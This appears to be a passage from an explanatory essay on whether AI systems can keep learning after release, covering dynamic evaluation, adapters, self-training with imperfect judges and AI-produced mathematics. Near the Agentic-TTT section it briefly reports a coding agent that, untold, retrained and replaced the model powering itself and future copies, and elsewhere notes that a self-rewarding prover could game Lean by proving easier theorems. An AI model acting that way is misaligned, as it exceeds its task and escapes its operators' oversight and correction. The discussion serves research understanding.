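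Still, a good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With its TransHarness rules, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.4% on DeepSWE, while GPT-6 Astra scored 74% in a minimal scaffold. The difference is about three tasks out of 113, and Astra might have gained from similar rules.

Developers can build limits on output and checks before finishing into the next model or its standard scaffold, because these are useful almost everywhere. Tools for one environment are harder to replace. The freight company's code will be as unfamiliar to next year's model as the ARC-AGI-3 games were, so it will still need the script that checks the billing run.

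## What changes when the weights are updated after release?

The freight agent's notes and scripts leave its model unchanged, so the model has to reread the notes and work out what they mean on every job. If training moved that knowledge into the weights, the agent would have it from the start of each job, and the notes would no longer take up space in the context window. Byrnes thinks deep new concepts can only be learned by updating the weights. But updating weights is riskier than taking notes, because a bad update can affect everything the model does and isn't as easy to delete as a bad note.

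### One step on the text just read

The simplest form of test-time training is dynamic evaluation, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed for neural language models in 2010. The model predicts a short piece of text, sees what the text really was, and takes one small training step on it before predicting the next piece. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, added a pull back towards the original weights:

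$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(s_i) + \lambda\,(\theta_g - \theta_{i-1}).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before the update, and $L(s_i)$ measures how badly the model predicted the piece of text $s_i$. The gradient, $\nabla L(s_i)$, is the direction that would increase this error fastest, so the update subtracts it, scaled by the step size $\eta$, to reduce the error. The last term pulls the weights back towards $\theta_g$, their values at the end of ordinary training, with strength $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the basic method.

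This works because text repeats itself. A document that mentions an unusual name once will probably mention it again. On a set of Wikipedia articles, a refined version of the rule cut a small model's perplexity from 66.1 to 44.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. An alternative method that stored recent words without changing any weights reached only 52.0, so the updates captured more than a list of recent words.

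The technique later fell out of use. *Dynamic Evaluation*, an article on the writer Gwern's website, attributes this to a preference for models that are simple to deploy, the rise of cloud services, and an emphasis on serving many requests over serving each one well. A model that learns from each document separately also needs a separate set of weights for each, which takes a lot of memory. Krause and colleagues tried to reduce this memory use by keeping the trained weights fixed and updating only 250,000 added numbers in a model with 46 million weights. This achieved about 70% of the improvement from updating all the weights.

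### Small additions to a fixed model

Most current methods use the same trick. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each large table of weights $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the addition affects the result. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form an adapter. An operator can store adapters separately, load one when a customer needs it and remove it afterwards.

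Training an adapter normally takes many steps, but a separate network can learn to generate one directly from a document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to produce adapters that let a language model answer questions about a document without having it in the context window. They trained the network to make these answers match, as closely as possible, those the model gave with the document in its context window. The trained network could convert a new document into an adapter in under a second. On questions about short passages, a model using only the adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context window.

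The adapter also saved memory. The model needed over 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question with a 128,000-token text in its window, but less than 50 megabytes with an adapter. For a long document that people ask about repeatedly, changing the weights can therefore use less memory than having the model reread the text each time.

That model had only two billion parameters. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. With the adapter for an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, and nothing in its context window, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This shows that the model can recite much of a document, but not that it can use it. *vSFT* (2026) uses networks of this kind to turn a supervisor's spoken or written corrections into weight updates,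 which is closer to what an employer would want.

These methods put knowledge in the weights, but they don't obviously give the model the deeper understanding Byrnes has in mind. The second network learns to imitate a model that has the document in its context window. If that model can't understand a linear algebra textbook, an adapter that imitates it perfectly won't understand the textbook either.

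### Learning without forgetting

A toy model with one weight shows why new training can destroy old abilities. Suppose the best weight is 1 for the old task and 3 for the new one, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best weight. Training on the new task alone moves the weight from 1 to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks moves the weight to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights, so some setting often suits both tasks, but training on new material alone does not steer the weights toward it.

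One remedy is to mix old material into the new training, though this requires keeping the old material and spending compute to train on it again. Another is Krause and colleagues' rule, which pulls the weights back towards their original values. This protects old abilities but gradually erases new ones. With $\lambda = 0.01$, about 37% of an update's direct effect remains after 100 more steps.

In a third remedy, the model being trained writes its own training examples. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had small Qwen3 models play two simple grid games without being told the rules. After playing, the model wrote down general lessons. A frozen copy of the model then acted as a teacher, with the lessons in its context window. The student, which was the model being trained, did not have the lessons. It wrote a response to a position in the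 game, and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities provided the feedback, so nobody had to supply a score.

In the more common version of this method, the teacher writes the responses and the student copies them. Dong and colleagues compared the two versions on a standard instruction-following test unrelated to the games. The student that trained on its own responses stayed close to its original score, while the one that copied the teacher got clearly worse. A plausible reason is that a model's own responses are already likely under its current weights, so learning from them requires a smaller change. But the comparison used only one model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and one test of its old abilities, so there could still be losses elsewhere.

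Moving the lessons into the weights also worked better than leaving them in the context window. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5% of games with no lessons, 18.2% with lessons in its context window, and 21.4% after training on them. The trained model could beat the one with lessons in its context window because it trained on further games, beyond those the lessons came from. Raw records of play helped much less than lessons, raising the win rate to 10.9% in the context window and 7.8% after training. By contrast, several studies of larger models found that raw records often beat written summaries.

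In the other game, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 31.1% after training on its own lessons and 22.7% after training on lessons from a larger model. When the updated model played again and wrote new lessons, another round of training brought further gains. This is a complete loop of acting, learning and acting better, but the games were tiny (one used a grid of nine squares), and each round of training used at least 1,280 games.

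Separate adapters avoid the problem more directly. They leave the original weights unchanged, so the operator can restore every old ability by removing the adapter. But what the system learns is then split across many adapters. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, warn that storing an adapter for every document can become unsustainable as documents keep arriving, and they test ways of merging several into one of fixed size. To grow far beyond its training, a system would need to combine what it learned from different jobs, and keeping separate adapters doesn't by itself make that possible.

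### Training on a single unsolved problem

A model can also train on the problem it is trying to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which does this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model makes 512 attempts at the problem, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates a LoRA adapter. The system repeats this 50 times, for a total of 25,600 attempts and a cost of about $500. New attempts usually start from an earlier solution. The system favours solutions that have led to good results but also tries some that it has used less often.

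Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is an attempt's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the best attempts count. If $\beta$ is 3, an attempt that scores 2 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 1. The system adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, since a value that is too high early on makes training unstable.

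When the TTT-Discover paper appeared in January 2026, the method had set records on most of the problems the team tried. One was a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about dividing a list of whole numbers into two equal sets. The best human upper bound for the constant involved was 0.380927. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for solutions with a fixed model, had lowered it to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. On one type of chip, TTT-Discover's program for a common operation in protein-folding software took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. The method would also have narrowly won two past programming contests, although in one it started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth.

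It fell just short of AlphaEvolve on one inequality, only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, and didn't beat the best human programs in a second chip competition. On the Erdős problem, the best of 25,600 attempts by the unmodified model also beat AlphaEvolve, with 0.380906, so part of that improvement came from making many attempts.

An experiment on the protein-folding operation separates the effects of training from those of building on earlier solutions. It used a different chip, on which the best human program took 1,371 microseconds:

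| Best running time, in microseconds | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights updated | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Updating the weights made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. It helped a lot when the model could also build on earlier solutions, and only the two together beat the human record. The special objective also mattered. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the average score, the best time was 1,986, hardly better than with fixed weights. These are single runs on one problem, but they suggest weight updates are most useful when the model also has an external record of what has worked.

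TTT-Discover needs a score that can rise gradually. A program that runs in 1,900 microseconds instead of 2,000 gets a better score, so the system can learn from a small improvement. If attempts are scored only as right or wrong and they all fail, they all get the same score and the system has nothing to learn from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this the most important problem for future work. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. It trains only a small model to suggest changes, while a larger fixed model writes the solutions. This method still needs a program that can score every attempt.

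Scores also don't always measure what people want. TTT-Discover improved scores on the standard measure for removing noise from data on gene activity in single cells. But Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights.

The system is also an odd example of learning after release, because it is designed to solve one problem, after which the updated model is no longer needed. It would count as deployment-time learning only if someone kept the adapter and it helped with later tasks, which the experiments didn't test. They show that training can help a model get further on a problem it is already working on, but not that a system can become a better mathematician by working through one problem after another.

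### When the model decides to train itself

In all these methods, people decide when training happens and what it should teach. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) gives some of that choice to the model. For each question, the model can answer directly, load an adapter it made earlier, or train a new one using one of five methods. Some of these five learn from a document or a few examples that come with the question. Another needs several similar questions, so the model can set questions aside until it has enough. The model keeps each new adapter in a library with a short description of its purpose.

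Offering these choices to Qwen2.5-7B without training it to use them barely helped. The model answered 25.6% of the test questions correctly on its own and 27.1% with the new options. Lu and Kankanhalli then trained it to make the choices, first on examples of good decisions and then by rewarding decisions that improved its answers, which raised its score to 51.0%. Over three runs of 176 questions each, training turned 141 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones. The model reused an existing adapter for 100 questions, which helped on 61 and hurt on one.

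The test questions exaggerate how useful this would be in ordinary work, because the researchers chose mostly questions that training had helped with in an earlier check. The choice of method also mattered a lot, since applying one method, SEAL, to everything improved answers about short passages but lowered the share of correct mathematics answers by 37 percentage points. Penalizing the model for using computation made it more selective. A moderate penalty cut the computation it used for training by about 30% and slightly improved its answers.

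A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 43.2% to 62.1%, a smaller gain from a higher starting score. Dividing each model's gain by its largest possible gain, as Asawa and colleagues do, gives about 33% for the larger model and 34% for the smaller one. The larger model still got worse at logic games and medical questions, so it sometimes trained when it should have just answered.

Agentic-TTT is self-directed in a limited sense: the model decides what to learn and what to reuse, but it chooses from options that people wrote. Other experiments leave more to the model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights and also works on repairing a damaged copy of itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent was given a routine maintenance job. Although nobody had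 told it to train anything, the agent retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

### Context and weights compared

None of this settles whether the freight company should store its agent's experience in context or in weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly, using Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The model had to fix 22 bugs in a Python library called xarray, do 21 file-management jobs in a simulated set of apps (AppWorld), make 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory (ScienceWorld), and repair 44 queries for a financial database (BIRD).

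The agent worked through each environment in five different orders. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and only those 16 counted towards its score. It then learned from the results and made further attempts, which gave it more experience for later tasks. The score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with new ones, not how well the agent repeated a task it had already seen.

To learn through context, the agent reread full records of its earlier attempts. The researchers tried four policies: the agent kept either the best attempt from every round or only successful ones, and when the records reached the limit of about 76,000 tokens, it either dropped the oldest or stopped adding new ones.

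The researchers also tried two ways of updating the weights, both using a LoRA adapter. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. SDPO gives a copy of the model a hint, such as a successful attempt at the same task, and trains the original to respond as the copy would. Combining five context settings (none or one of the four policies) with three weight settings (fixed, GRPO or SDPO) gives 14 ways of learning and one baseline that doesn't learn.

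| What the agent could change | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, with SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, with GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context, with the best policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same context policy and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
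| Same context policy and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone added 20.6 percentage points, and GRPO alone added 8.2. Together they added 22.8, though they might have added almost 29 if the agent had learned different things from each. The agent could evidently have gained most of what it got from GRPO by rereading its records. SDPO alone made the agent slightly worse overall and much worse in AppWorld, so updating weights on relevant experience does not guarantee improvement.

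The last 2.2 points are uncertain, since the two means have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. Under three of the four context policies, including the best one, adding GRPO helped in only 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations of environment and task order. If GRPO were equally likely to help or hurt, it would still help in at least 13 of 20 about 13% of the time. But under the fourth policy GRPO helped in all 20 and raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8%. It also helped in two further environments that the researchers tried with a single task order. GRPO probably improves on context alone, though not by much when the agent already manages its records well.

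Updating the weights may have added caution. Agents that reread their records saved time by no longer looking up things they already knew. In AppWorld, for example, they almost stopped consulting the documentation. But they also skipped checks that each new task needed. By the last database task in one run, none of the agent's 16 attempts queried the database before submitting an answer, while the unmodified model always queried it first.

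In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates. In one attempt, an agent using context alone found the bill and the right people, asked each for $31.25, and submitted without checking. With GRPO added, the agent calculated that a quarter of $119 is $29.75, read back its three requests, and then submitted. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for context alone. Across the four environments, adding GRPO kept most of the reduction in lookups and restored some of the checks. In the xarray tasks, agents more often ran the same test before and after changing the code. Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that these results don't prove that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

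A rule such as "check the amounts before submitting" might have the same effect as GRPO with almost no compute, but the experiment didn't test this. GRPO's advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance which checks matter.

The researchers also tested some of the trained agents' records and adapters separately. On xarray tasks that one agent had already seen, it succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both its records and its adapter, 32.1% with only the adapter, and 23.6% with only the records. The weights therefore held something useful that didn't depend on the records. But the agents had mostly learned how to work in one environment, and the results were mixed when the researchers moved adapters to others. The AppWorld adapter alone did worse than the original model even in AppWorld.

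### What a small model can show

Mirtaheri and colleagues used a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small enough that they could run 300 experiments under the same conditions. Few groups could afford that many with a leading model. The results are good evidence that context and weight updates can complement each other, that some updates do harm, and that a few records can help a lot. In the xarray tasks, some agents had room for records of only about three of the 21 earlier tasks, yet more than doubled their success rate.

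The results are much less informative about how much a leading model could improve. Such a model may already check its work, which would leave GRPO less to restore. It might also learn more from its records or make better use of weight updates, as the larger models in Dong and colleagues' experiments generally did. The experiment also limited each weight update to a small adapter and turned off the model's extended reasoning.

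The experiments are also short, which may favor context. A record is useful as soon as it is in the context window, but the window eventually fills, while weights can keep changing. BIRD had about twice as many tasks as the other environments, and only there did GRPO alone do slightly better than the best context policy (33.1% against 32.7%). That difference is too small to prove anything, but it is consistent with weight updates catching up over time. The freight agent might do thousands of jobs in a year, far more than in any experiment here.

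### Why most products don't update their weights for each user

Claude Code adapts to a particular user through notes. Cursor updates its model's weights, but every customer gets the same new version. A shared update suits lessons that help all programmers, but it is less suitable for the freight company's billing rules, which would be useless or even harmful to everyone else.

Storing a full model for each customer would be expensive. At one byte per weight, a 284-billion-parameter model takes up 284 gigabytes, so 1,000 customers would need 284 terabytes. The operator would also lose much of the saving from processing many customers' requests together with one set of weights. Adapters greatly reduce this problem. If each took 50 megabytes, as in the small model that Charakorn and colleagues tested, 1,000 would fit in 50 gigabytes. Adapters for a larger model would be bigger, and the operator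 would still have to load the right one for each request, but storage alone doesn't seem a decisive obstacle.

Collecting experience to train on may be harder. GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same task, and Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent made 32 attempts at each task. The freight agent can't send a customer 32 versions of an invoice to see which one gets paid. The company could build a copy of its billing system for practice, but it would still need a reliable way to score the attempts.

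## Can a system learn from its own experiments and judge the results?

A learner that can't score its attempts can still practise, but it won't gain much. Suppose the freight agent gets one bug fix in ten right. If it writes ten fixes and runs a perfect test suite on them, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can save as an example. If it picks one at random instead, its chance of being right is still 10%.

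Pope generalised this in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, arguing that a system can learn without a teacher only if it is better at recognising its good outputs than at producing them. It can then produce many, score them and train on the best. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Test suites similarly make code easier to check than to write. But an agent that can't write a good letter to an angry customer may not recognise one either.

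### When the judge makes mistakes

Most judges are imperfect, and heavy use exposes more of their errors. alphai.cz's *From solving word problems to proof juries* (2026) traces this problem back to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. OpenAI had a model write many solutions to each question and trained a second model, a verifier, to rank them. The more solutions the model wrote, the more wrong ones there were that the verifier could mistakenly rank highly.

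Repeated selection makes this worse. Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are right, 89% contain ordinary mistakes and 1% contain mistakes that its judge can't see. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the ordinary mistakes and all of the hidden ones. The system trains on whatever the judge accepts, so its next batch of answers has the same mix as the accepted ones. After $k$ rounds, the share of each type is

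$$s_i(k) = \frac{s_i(0)\,a_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j s_j(0)\,a_j^{\,k}},$$

where $s_i(0)$ is its starting share and $a_i$ is the chance that the judge accepts it.

| Rounds of selection | Right | Ordinary mistakes | Hidden mistakes | Share the judge would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 19% |
| 1 | 48% | 47% | 5% | 53% |
| 3 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 90% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% |
| 22 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

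The system improves greatly in the first three rounds. After that it gets worse, because the judge occasionally rejects a right answer but never rejects a hidden mistake. The judge's approval keeps rising, so if it were the only measure, the system would appear to improve steadily throughout. Real training is messier, and a developer would probably check the answers in some other way before round 22. But the example shows why early gains from self-training are weak evidence of further gains.

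A better judge can repair the damage. If the judge learned to catch half of the hidden mistakes after round 22, five more rounds would bring the share of right answers to about 95%. So it matters a great deal whether a system's judgement can improve along with its other abilities.

### Proof checkers and mathematicians

AlphaZero could reliably judge the results of its chess games because its simulator detects checkmate without error. Proof assistants such as Lean provide a similar check for mathematics. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. An AI system can generate proofs, discard those that fail, and train on the rest.

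Before such tools existed, mathematicians relied on their own sense of plausibility, which Byrnes calls discernment. He compares it to the error signal in training, except that the mathematician generates it internally. Discernment can keep someone dissatisfied with a muddled idea for years, until they find a better way of seeing it. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of large parts of mathematics, felt slow and clumsy next to his colleagues, but he had exceptional discernment.

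Byrnes thinks that Pope underrates this ability, because discernment can improve without any external source of truth. People who think about mathematics for long enough get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important. Discernment also works in any subject, including law, military strategy and running a business. Perfect external judges exist only in narrow areas such as chess, video games and formal proof, where Lean can check the work.

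A cynic might reply that those are the fields where people have made little progress, and that military strategists, for example, give up bad ideas only after losing battles. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it is far too strong. The objection does at least suggest that human discernment works better when something occasionally corrects it. Even mathematicians can be corrected by each other's objections or by a counterexample.

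### New data or better judgement?

The two writers also disagree about what AI systems would need most. Pope thinks the search for new training data could bring fast progress, and imagines a system that gets better at bioengineering by repeatedly and quickly gathering and analysing biological data. He argues that people became so general by widening their own "training data", largely through science, so there is no reason to expect AI to become suddenly more general without new data to match.

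Byrnes takes this to mean that one could measure how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new datasets and training runs, an idea he calls "complete nonsense". Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they know what to measure and how to interpret the results. In neuroscience, his own field, he often finds that the data he needs is already in published papers, but nobody has analysed it properly.

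This is a little unfair to Pope, whose cycle includes analysis and whose condition for learning without a teacher is entirely about judgement. But they differ on how much a system could gain from better judgement alone. Suppose a fault has 1,024 equally likely causes. An engineer who tests them one at a time needs about 512 tests on average, while one who can always design a test that rules out half of the remaining causes needs ten. Good judgement makes each test about fifty times as useful, but even better judgement can't reduce the average below ten if each test gives only a yes or a no.

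Byrnes's view therefore fits fields where people choose their experiments badly or leave good data unused. Pope's view fits fields where no existing data contains the missing facts. Pure mathematics needs no new data, so it is the best field for seeing what judgement can do.

### The mathematics of 2026

When Byrnes wrote his essay in January 2025, no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an unreleased model. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at OpenAI's prices, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each.

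OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and, on October 6, published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. One manuscript proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out, has no zero with a real part above 7/8. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

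*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to check, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

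About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error. But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the code, so someone still has to check that this is the intended theorem. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A system that rewarded itself for every proof Lean accepted, without checking the statements, could learn to prove easier theorems than the ones it was given.

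The manuscripts without Lean code may reveal more about judgement. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. If the rest hold up, the model, or whatever process OpenAI used to select its work, is good at recognising a valid proof without a formal check. OpenAI had been training for this ability; in February, a researcher quoted in its *first proof submissions* described a new model meant to think for many hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions".

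In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how the model was trained, or whether it wrote each proof in one go or worked back and forth with Lean. He thought the results might be a step towards general intelligence, or might come from a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't work outside mathematics.

Recognising a valid proof is also only part of what Byrnes means by discernment. One October paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this one for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She found its citations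 irrelevant and the new construction at its centre bizarre, but she also thought that mathematicians had a lot to learn from it. A proof checker can establish that such a construction works, but not whether it is a one-off trick or an idea worth building on.

### Did one proof help with the next?

OpenAI's model may not have changed at all after solving 372 open problems, whereas a mathematician who had solved that many would be much better at mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that OpenAI generated almost all of the results with a single agent and a single prompt, and that each took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. If each run started afresh, the model had the same abilities on the last problem as on the first. The results would then show how much a model can do with what it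 learned in training and a few hours of thought, but they would not be evidence of deployment-time learning.

The papers contain some signs of accumulation. A 62-page proof depends on two other new results in the release. It concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Four papers also cite the result on the zeta function. An earlier theorem can make a later proof possible. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so in most cases outsiders can't tell whether somebody gave the model an earlier paper or the model proved the supporting theorem during the same job. A stateless baseline would also help here, in which OpenAI gave the model the later problems without the earlier papers and counted how many it still solved.

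Other mathematical projects show learning between attempts more clearly, though none involved a released system teaching itself. The model OpenAI described in February was still in training when staff tried it on First Proof, a set of research problems. It solved two at first and, in the company's estimation, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI, rather than the model itself, was changing the weights. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, OpenAI used ten thousand agents that exchanged intermediate results for its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Those agents built on each other's discoveries, but only within a single problem.

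A public website, Left to Solve, comes closer. Anyone can point an agent at one of its 57,410 open problems. The agent gets a brief containing everything known about the problem, and its answer counts if it passes a proof checker. A "graveyard" records each failed attempt and why it failed. The site has a version of all three ingredients that Byrnes lists, with the memory stored outside any one agent. However, only 1,939 problems, about 3%, have been stated in Lean so far.

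Good problems could also run short, even in mathematics. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in September, Terence Tao warned that AI is using up the supply of fruitful open problems like a non-renewable resource. A rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

### Research that a test can score

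AI research could be especially important for self-directed learning, because a system good at it might improve how it learns. Some of this research has a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. When a failure is measurable, an agent can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, even if it can't predict well which will.

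Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth starting, usually long before they have results to measure. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts in about 55 pairs (60%), compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A model that guessed at random would do at least as well about 4% of the time. Since 60% was the best score among several models, luck could explain quite a lot of it. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two scored near chance and one below it.

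Models that were solving famous open problems in mathematics did little better than chance when choosing between research proposals. The test is small, and it measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, so a model with unusually good judgement might score badly. But nothing in the results suggests that this kind of judgement has improved as quickly as mathematical ability.

Asking more copies of a model to judge a result might not help much. If 101 judges were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

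### Experiments in a laboratory

An AI system can also learn from physical experiments. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) had a search program choose a robot's experiments. The goal was to find mixtures that use light to release hydrogen from water, and the program could vary ten quantities. After each batch, it updated its estimates and chose new mixtures that looked promising or whose results were hard to predict. In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. The program did learn from experiments it had chosen, but people had picked the ingredients, and an instrument measured the hydrogen, so there was little doubt about which mixtures were better.

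Judging results was much harder for A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described how the lab tried to make solid compounds that existed only as computer predictions. Software proposed recipes based on the scientific literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Another program then used X-ray measurements to estimate how much of the target had formed. If the yield was too low, the system chose a new recipe using its growing record of observed reactions. The original paper reported success with 41 of 58 targets in 17 days.

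In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the evidence and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They argued that automated analysis of this kind of X-ray data was not yet reliable and that many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted. This supports Byrnes's side of the argument. A-Lab could collect plenty of new data, but it misread some, and a misread result in its record of reactions could lead it to choose worse recipes later. Both laboratories are old by AI standards, and today's models might interpret the measurements better.

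### Feedback that only the world can give

Many valuable skills have no instrument or proof checker to score them. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that practice with real feedback is the scarce input for AI progress, and that a company that fully automated AI research inside a data centre would not quickly get a system that was good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving its test scores without getting much better at the work the tests represent.

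Reed thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise. Programmers have left behind an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the written record is commentary and advice, and learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess articles instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, where a model can write convincing strategy advice and still play badly. He argues that more efficient learning wouldn't solve this if the relevant data doesn't exist.

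Reed gives two answers to the objection that an AI could simulate the missing experience. First, automatic judges are imperfect. By his account, human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, so a system could raise its score without producing more code that anyone wants. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale, and a simulator can't reveal preferences that its designers don't know. The freight company could simulate its billing run quite accurately, but not how its customers would react to a new late fee.

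The second answer is right about what a simulation can't contain, but it doesn't show that a system has to practise every skill in the real world. Flight simulators leave a lot out and still help pilots. Recent models have also become much better at learning unfamiliar games during play, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so they may need less practice at each new task than Reed assumes. He considers a version of this objection, in which an isolated AI develops a learning method so good that it masters everything soon after leaving the data centre. He doubts that the AI could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to test them on. The success with unfamiliar games suggests that artificial problems can get a system part of the way to such a method, although a player can still find out whether it has won a game.

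Reed's argument is mainly about systems that are cut off from the world, and it makes learning after release look more important. A released agent deals with real customers, bugs and deadlines, which he thinks a data centre lacks. But most of the feedback it gets is not very informative. The freight agent might reword its invoices and find that customers pay two days sooner that month, when the real reason is that there was a public holiday the month before. To find out, the company could send the old wording to a random half of its customers and the new wording to the rest. An agent that could design and run such tests itself would learn far more from its work than one that waited for comments, provided that the company allowed it to experiment on its customers.

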